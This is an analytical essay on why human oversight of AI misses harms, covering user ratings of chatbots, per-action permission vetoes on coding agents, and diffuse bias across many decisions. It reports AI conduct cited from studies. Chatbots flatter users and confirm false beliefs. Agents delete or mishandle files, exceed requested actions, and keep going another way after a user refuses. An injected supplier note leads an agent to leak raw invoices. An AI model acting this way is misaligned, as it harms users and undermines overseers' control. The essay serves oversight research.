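With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed modest differences. But the default model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one test, so there may not have been much more approval to gain. In that case, user ratings would do more to stop developers from making a model less flattering than to make it more flattering. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference between the versions in how good the final emails were or how often people changed their minds, so the flattery did no measurable harm on these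 tasks.

### Approval in real conversations with Claude

Experiments show what people do when researchers give them a flattering chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

The study looked for three ways a conversation might lead someone to act against her own interests or values. It might distort her picture of reality, for example by confirming a belief that the government is following her. It might replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's, as when she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict. Or it might take over decisions that depend on her values, as when she sends a break-up message that the chatbot wrote. Claude models graded each conversation's potential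 for such harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential to distort reality was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

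Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average where people had acted or made judgements against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs. Some of these people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory, and most of them still believed it.

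This contrast comes partly from the method, which treated regret as one of the main signs that people had acted against their values. People who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The method would have missed those who acted against their values without realising it, or who never came back to say so. The finding about false beliefs is more telling because it suggests people can be harmed and remain satisfied. That is also a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A survey a month later might reach someone who regrets a message, but someone who still believes the conspiracy theory may be as grateful to the chatbot as before.

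The researchers also saw only single conversations, not what people did afterwards, so they could identify the potential for harm but not whether harm occurred. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone looking for reassurance might have given a thumbs-up to any reply that was kind, including one that gently disagreed.

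### From thumbs to comparisons

Sharma and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate these possibilities, using a preference model (also called a reward model). If people would choose the harmful answers over others to the same request, a preference model might have learned to score the harmful ones higher.

The researchers had Claude write 360 prompts to draw out such answers, such as requests for a moral verdict on someone else. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a second model to mark those that could cause the three harms. They then used a preference model to select the best reply from increasingly large groups, which imitates training the chatbot harder to score well with it. If the preference model favoured harmful replies, their share of the selected replies would rise as the groups grew.

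The share hardly changed, so the above-average approval in the thumbs data doesn't carry over in any simple way to the signal that developers train on. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so it doesn't directly record what users would choose. The marking was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect, and the prompts weren't typical of what people ask.

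Even so, the preference model sometimes picked a harmful reply when a better one was available, and giving it more replies to choose from didn't make this rarer. For comparison, the researchers simulated a preference model that always avoids harmful replies when it can. A developer who wants fewer harmful replies would need to reward the chatbot directly for avoiding them, because the ordinary preference model gave it almost no incentive to change on these prompts.

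## What gets past a person who can veto each action?

A veto can stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas ratings and corrections mostly change what a system does later. This matters because people often can't repair what an agent has done. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where they could judge recoverability, 40 per cent involved damage that nobody could fully undo.

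Vetoes are also common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. Most research on vetoes concerns coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Before running a command that might do damage, the agent shows the user a permission request, which she approves or refuses.

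A harmful action can get past the reviewer because the request doesn't show the harm, or because it does and she approves it anyway. Reading more carefully helps only in the second case.

### Actions the agent never proposes

One of the clinic's patients has started tablets that require a check after two weeks. If the agent never proposes phoning him, the doctor has no request to refuse. Even if she read every request that month carefully, her record of approvals would look the same as if no patient had needed a call.

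A person who can veto each action can also overlook a better option that the agent passed over. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people did eight online tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a ticked box that shares the visitor's data unless she unticks it. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task as refusal.

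People avoided 10 of the 16 tricks more often when they supervised than when they worked alone, 4 equally often and 2 less often. (The paper counts the 4 ties as improvements, giving 14.) Avoidance of the ticked box, for instance, rose from 33 to 80 per cent. Some of the improvement came from Operator, which on its own had avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Supervisors' avoidance rates on those 5 ranged from 25 to 82 per cent. These figures are rough because only about 11 people met each trick in each condition.

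But supervisors noticed less of what was on the page. They reported no manipulation 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Another went back to the site later and disagreed with a choice that had seemed fine at first. A doctor who approves a reasonable drug may likewise never consider a better one the agent left out.

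A veto can cause omissions too. In a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action refused about 6 per cent of the actions their own task required. In the clinic, such refusals would leave patients without drugs they needed, and an audit of approved orders wouldn't find these cases.

### Effects the request does not state

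Suppose the agent asks to run a program that merges duplicate patient records. The doctor has approved this request every Monday for a year. Last week, a faulty update made the program also delete allergy notes. The request is still the same line of text, so she approves it again. This is a blind spot in the strict sense, because she sees the same request whether or not the program is harmful.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made of 102 pairs of tasks. In both tasks of a pair, a user asks a coding agent to run a tool, with the same request and the same command. The tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file in one task and is harmless in the other. The approvers were AI models, but a person who read only the same text would have no better way to tell the two tasks apart.

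| What the automated approver had to go on | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver saw only the text of a command, it prevented harm by suspecting nearly every command, so it also blocked most of the harmless counterparts. A prediction of the command's effects made it safer but no better at recognising harmless commands. Only a trial run improved both safety and recognition of harmless commands. In a trial run, the system saves the state of the user's files, runs the command with the network disconnected, and lists what changed. If the approver objects, the system restores the saved state.

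A trial run can miss harm if the program behaves differently next time, or if an attacker splits a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands. It also works only for effects inside the computer. The clinic could use a trial run to discover that a program deletes allergy notes, but it can't test a patient taking a drug this way.

A programmer who receives such a request can often find the danger by reading the code, but this takes a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary build command that runs an attacker's code, which then reads the user's login keys. The programmer could in principle check all outside code before each build, but then using an agent would save her little time. The doctor can't do this check at all unless she can read code.

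### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Suppose a patient asks for help with back pain, a toothache and a cold in the same week, and the agent proposes paracetamol, co-codamol and a cold remedy. All three contain paracetamol. Each order is within the normal dose, but together they could exceed the safe daily maximum. A doctor who sees each order alone has no reason to refuse any of them. Even if her screen lists the patient's other orders, she has to add up the doses herself to find the danger.

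Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a fuller display helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Halfway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look right, but the user can recognise the problem only if she knows where the file's contents came from.

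Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. About two-thirds of the unsafe requests were recognisable only to someone who knew the earlier steps, while the rest were recognisable from the request itself.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
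| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The log made it possible for people to spot the harm, but they still approved nearly a third of the unsafe requests with every relevant fact on the screen. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the harm passed through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

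A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's finished work found errors faster with a new design and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Reviewers can also check actively and still miss a defect. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) kept testing the agent's work and looking over its results, but none ran the check that could reveal a hidden defect.

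Refusing one step doesn't necessarily stop a sequence either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and often the alternative is what the user wanted. But a doctor who refuses an order for 90 sleeping tablets may not want three orders for 30 either, and a plain refusal doesn't show whether she objects to that particular order or to the patient having 90 tablets at all.

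### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of what happens when the danger is written in the request itself. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only the text changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

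Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that it let through.

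The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Either way, fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Shorter sessions would therefore help only a little.

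Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. A week later, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to protect the files. Someone whose own work was at stake would probably read more carefully, but people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them. Even if real users were four times as likely to refuse as these testers, they would still approve nearly half of such commands.

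The comparison with auto mode is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The planted commands also looked dangerous, which makes them easier to catch for a model that judges actions largely by their text. In Wu and colleagues' test of hidden effects, which ran auto mode with another company's model making the decisions, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6 per cent when nothing checked the commands. So auto mode's advantage over people may be large for visible dangers but small for hidden ones.

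Testers may also have missed the command because they weren't expecting one. Hossain's volunteers, who saw a dangerous request half the time, refused 45 per cent of the dangerous requests even with the barest display. The two studies used different people and different dangers, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Claude Code users are more like the testers, because dangerous requests are presumably rare in ordinary work.

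Anthropic backed up the test with data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent.

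This result agrees with the test but is weaker evidence. Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other, so those who reviewed actions themselves may have had riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions and depend on a model's judgement of both the harm and what the user had asked for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

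Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, and the seeded test makes this easy to believe. The approval rate alone would be weak evidence, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9 per cent.

Real users also refuse requests for other reasons, such as the agent misunderstanding the task. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is dangerous. A user who catches every dangerous request and refuses 2.9 per cent of the rest will approve about 97 per cent overall. A user who catches none of them and refuses 3.0 per cent of the rest will also approve about 97 per cent. We can tell these two users apart with a seeded test, but not from their overall approval rates.

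The same is true of changes over time. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. A rise from 93 to 97 could mean that users had stopped paying attention, that agents had started proposing better actions, or that the software had changed which actions it asked about.

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. This is plausible because a plan comes once, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change. A request to run a command may come after dozens of others that afternoon, and refusing it delays work the user wants finished.

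Yet the gap could arise without any difference in attention, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to any given step, independently of the others. The chance that she objects to at least one step in a plan of n steps is

1 − 0.97^n

For 16 steps, this is 39 per cent. People may also reject a plan just to ask for a change, such as a different layout for a web page, so the figure doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

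Plans make some harms easier to see. If the clinic's agent proposes to check each request, place the order and write the log entry, the doctor can notice that nobody will ring the patient. She could also see that three orders in one plan contain the same drug. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the specifics of an action, such as a dose of 50 milligrams where the doctor would have written 5.

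### When people stop reading, or the agent stops asking

A veto can't stop a harmful action if the user has switched it off. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent was running in a mode that approved its actions automatically, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it (a few reports belong in both groups). Users therefore more often failed to look at the action at all than looked and missed the danger.

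The reports can't be used to estimate how often vetoes fail, because people post about disasters and rarely about sessions where nothing went wrong. The user was usually not the only problem. Mistakes by the underlying AI model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it, including its safeguards, contributed to those in 218.

Switching off the veto seems to be normal, judging by usage figures from Anthropic. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking permission. Most of these rules covered an entire programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Wang and colleagues note that choosing "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that the products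 they studied have no systematic way to narrow them again. If the clinic's doctor chooses it for a routine blood-pressure drug, she may also be approving orders placed next year.

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said that when work was due in three hours, they tested what the agent had produced but shipped it without reading it. Because these are self-reports, the true share who skim is probably higher.

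People save their attention for requests that look risky. Three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain wider powers over the computer, and nearly two-thirds did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read files than change them. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it gives least protection against the hidden effects and harmless-looking sequences described above, including leaks, which usually start with an agent reading something.

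Some users approve actions less carefully but make up for it by watching the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches the whole task may notice that the agent is going in the wrong direction, which a single request wouldn't show. But an interruption may come too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong address.

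### Approving with the facts in view

If constant requests wear people out, one solution is to let them set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. The tasks required 11 actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

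One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven that went too far. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Share approved when the assistant asked |
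|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model passed on some actions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules first | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133. Every action involving private data was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

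People who had written rules may have approved more because they felt that choosing "ask" had already dealt with the risk. But the study did not isolate the effect of writing rules, and this group saw requests only for the types of action they had marked "ask". The lower blocking rate is stronger evidence than the approval rate, though only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

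Neither a blind spot nor fatigue explains these approvals well, because each request described the action in plain language, including any cost or recipient, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Even people who saw every action approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. They may have liked the idea in some cases. Nearly everyone let the assistant ring the airport to confirm the flight, which is helpful, while only a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan counted both as going too far, because the standard was what the task authorised rather than what the person might welcome.

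A simulation is also a poor guide to how people would guard their own money and messages. Still, it shows that people may see exactly what an agent proposes and still let it exceed its instructions, a limit on vetoes that better displays and shorter sessions won't remove. They may not notice that this weakens their control. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups whose arrangements blocked the most and the least.

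## Why do thinly spread harms escape case-by-case review?

Suppose the clinic's agent also decides which patients get a same-day call from a doctor. It grants 50 per cent of requests from English speakers and 45 per cent from patients who need an interpreter, although the two groups are equally ill. A doctor reviews its decisions one at a time. In each group, 45 per cent of patients clearly need a call, 50 per cent clearly don't, and 5 per cent are borderline, meaning the doctor would accept either decision. The agent grants the borderline requests from English speakers and refuses those from patients who need an interpreter.

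The doctor will agree with every decision, however carefully she reads, because no file contains a mistake. The harm is a property of the whole set of decisions, as an average is. Diffuse harms are therefore hard to oversee through corrections and vetoes, which deal with one case at a time.

### How many cases reveal a gap?

The doctor could find the gap by keeping a tally, but she would need a lot of cases. If the true approval rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed from each group is roughly

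n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50 and 45 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Suppose she reviews forty cases, twenty from each group. She should expect about nine approvals among the patients who need an interpreter and ten among the others. In nearly a third of such samples, the patients who need an interpreter will have more approvals by chance. A statistical test would detect the gap about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm if there were no gap. At forty cases a day, she would need 78 days of records to detect the gap reliably.

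### Professionals overseeing a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this problem with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

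First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They did timed arithmetic and decided how much of a borrowed stake to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

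Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair one, or no advice. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet this weak influence was enough to change the overall pattern of their choices. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not reduce bias by nationality.

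Nobody could have seen this shift in their own 12 choices. The researchers found it by pooling almost 17,000 choices. They also found that the professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI advice. Oversight therefore left the models' bias in place and added the overseers' own.

In interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they believed they were good at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities that a model might miss. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers may not be typical, but their account could help explain why the warning about discrimination didn't prevent it, since overseers who are looking for what is special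 about each applicant aren't looking for patterns across applicants.

Pay may also have influenced the professionals. The generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91 per cent against 85), so following it despite the warning could earn them more.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger influence in an experiment at the University of Washington. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, asked each to make four hiring decisions, and got usable data from 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention.

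Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate favoured one group by two to one. The researchers could then count how often each group came out ahead. They simulated the AI's advice so that they could control its bias, and based the moderate level on the behaviour of real language models. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
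|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

People matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when it was severely biased against them.

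These participants were not professional recruiters, and they had little to lose by following the AI. When four candidates are equally good, following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people would pass over a better candidate on an AI's advice. But it illustrates diffuse harm well, because an employer who checked any one shortlist would find three defensible choices, or at worst two and a mistake. The participants also had no reason to look for bias, since the researchers had told them the study was about whether AI advice resembled human choices and saved time.

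The two experiments differ on how closely people follow AI advice, perhaps because the European professionals had to choose between applicants who really differed and knew which traits the model favoured. In both experiments, the AI's bias affected the final decisions.

Wilson and colleagues also had people take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they saw the résumés. This appeared to make them about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. The individual comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant, so the result is only a promising lead.

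### When everyone gets the same good answer

Suppose thirty pupils each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and most of them get a well-written line comparing it to a river. Each pupil has a good answer and might give it a thumbs-up. No pupil can tell from one answer that most of the class has the same metaphor, but the teacher who reads all thirty will see the problem.

Raters may be partly responsible. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had marked both answers to the same request as equally correct. Raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if it was more typical, meaning that a model not trained on human preferences gave it a higher probability.

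The researchers then worked out what this does in RLHF. They assume that the reward model learns

score = true quality + a × log(original probability)

where a is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text, and the original probability is how likely the answer was before RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength k, that stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The best strategy for the model is then to give each answer a probability proportional to

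(original probability)^(1 + a/k) × exp(true quality / k)

If two jokes are equally good, the quality term cancels out and only the raters' preference for typical text separates them. Suppose the original model would tell the first joke 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. If a is 0.4 and k is 0.1, the exponent is 5, and the trained model tells the first joke 88 per cent of the time. A small preference that raters used to break ties has cut the second joke's share from 40 per cent to 12 per cent.

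*Verbalized Sampling* estimates *a* at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which original model supplies the probabilities. The estimates use the average probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. So they are good evidence that the bias exists, but not of how much variety a real chatbot loses.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly will have learned the raters' taste too. The paper also found that some models gave answers that were more varied than their target, so a loss of variety is not inevitable.

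### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how similar language models' answers are in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers using software that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same nine-word motto.

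A score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated ones. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a guide to the scale.

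Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example in the original paper, in which metaphors about time formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They labelled the original answers by content and found that 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned anything to do with weaving. Their count corrects the original description but hardly makes the answers look more varied.

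There is no human baseline to compare this with. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so thirty pupils without a chatbot might also have used it often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. If so, the spread of chatbots is already making it harder to measure their effect on variety in human writing.

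Users can get more variety by asking for it, but those who are happy with their first answer have no reason to ask. Zhang and colleagues had models give five answers along with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method worked about as well as just asking for many answers, or slightly worse. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by asking for something original that avoided clichés. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers they could classify to about 35 per cent, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

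### What a majority vote erases

People can also disagree about whether a single answer is harmful, and developers usually settle this by counting votes, which hides the disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows what this can leave out. The researchers had 123 people in the United States, recruited in similar numbers from several age and ethnic groups, rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Of the ratings from the 104 people whose work seemed careful, about 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

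Suppose that all 22 Latino and Latina raters call a conversation unsafe and the other 82 call it safe. The overall share of "unsafe" votes is 21 per cent, so the majority label is "safe". Now suppose that about a fifth of the raters in every group call a second conversation unsafe. The label is the same and the share is about the same. In the first conversation, the chatbot may have insulted a particular group, while in the second it may have made a remark that a few people in every group dislike. A developer who keeps only the label or the average can't distinguish the two cases.

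Most rating projects use three to five people per conversation. If a developer picked three of the 104 at random, there would be a 49 per cent chance of including none of the 22. With five, the chance would still be 30 per cent. The group's views would then be missing because the developer never asked for them, not because other raters outvoted them.

Real disagreements are rarely so neat, but groups of raters do differ. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues in which Black and LGBTQ raters judged toxic language significantly differently from people in neither group. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the DICES ratings to infer the rules each rater seemed to follow, such as treating any mention of a certain topic as unsafe. It found systematic differences between demographic groups in what people treated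 as a safety problem.

Raters can disagree for reasons other than their values. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a rater may have misunderstood the task, or that the instructions may be vague. Better training would help with misunderstandings and clearer wording with vague instructions, but a real difference in values calls for a decision about whose view should count. With few raters, these explanations are hard to tell apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied labels for hateful and offensive posts, notes that when three people split two to one, the dissenter may have misread the post.

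Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the conversations. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent of all the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", so a developer who relied on the majority would have passed them. The experts write the rules for raters, so they may have been applying the company's policy more strictly than the crowd rather than seeing more harm.

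Pairwise approval loses the same information. Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer answer A and 40 per cent always prefer answer B. With β at 1, the standard choice formula scores A about 0.4 points above B. The gap would be the same if everyone were undecided and picked A 60 per cent of the time. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, including the 40 per cent who always prefer B. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and found that reward models' scores matched the average human judgement less closely where people disagreed.

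Some people affected by an answer are not in any pool of raters. The raters of these 350 conversations all lived in the United States, and a second set of DICES conversations had raters only from the United States and India. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which studied AI-generated images, asked raters two questions: how harmful an image was to them, and how harmful it might be to others. The second question partly represents absent people, but only through the raters' guesses.

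### What it takes to monitor the whole set

An organisation can monitor totals as well as review individual cases. New York City already requires something similar. According to *BiasLab* (2026), employers there may not use automated tools to decide on hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias and the results are public. Such monitoring could find the gap in the clinic's same-day calls, so diffuse harm is a blind spot of case-by-case review rather than of human oversight in general. But monitoring totals requires three things that case-by-case review does not.

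Comparing outcomes between groups requires data on who belongs to which group. The fair models in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues ignored gender and nationality, yet the researchers could check the results for bias only because they had recorded both. A clinic that doesn't record who needs an interpreter can't compare those patients with others, however many cases it has. Outsiders have even less data. "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible", Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the Washington study, said in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Auditors can partly overcome this by giving a system identical applications under different names. In an earlier study of this kind, described in *BiasLab*, Wilson and Caliskan found that language models favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of cases. Such tests measure how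 the system behaves, but not what happens once people act on its advice.

Detecting a gap also requires enough cases, and the number rises steeply as the gap shrinks. By the same formula, a gap between 50 and 40 per cent takes about 380 cases per group, and one between 50 and 48 per cent takes about 9,800. The total is higher still when one group is small. If only one patient in twenty needs an interpreter, the clinic must collect more than 16,000 requests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its five-point gap. Checking many groups at once produces false alarms, because twenty comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level will produce one on average even if the system treats everyone alike.

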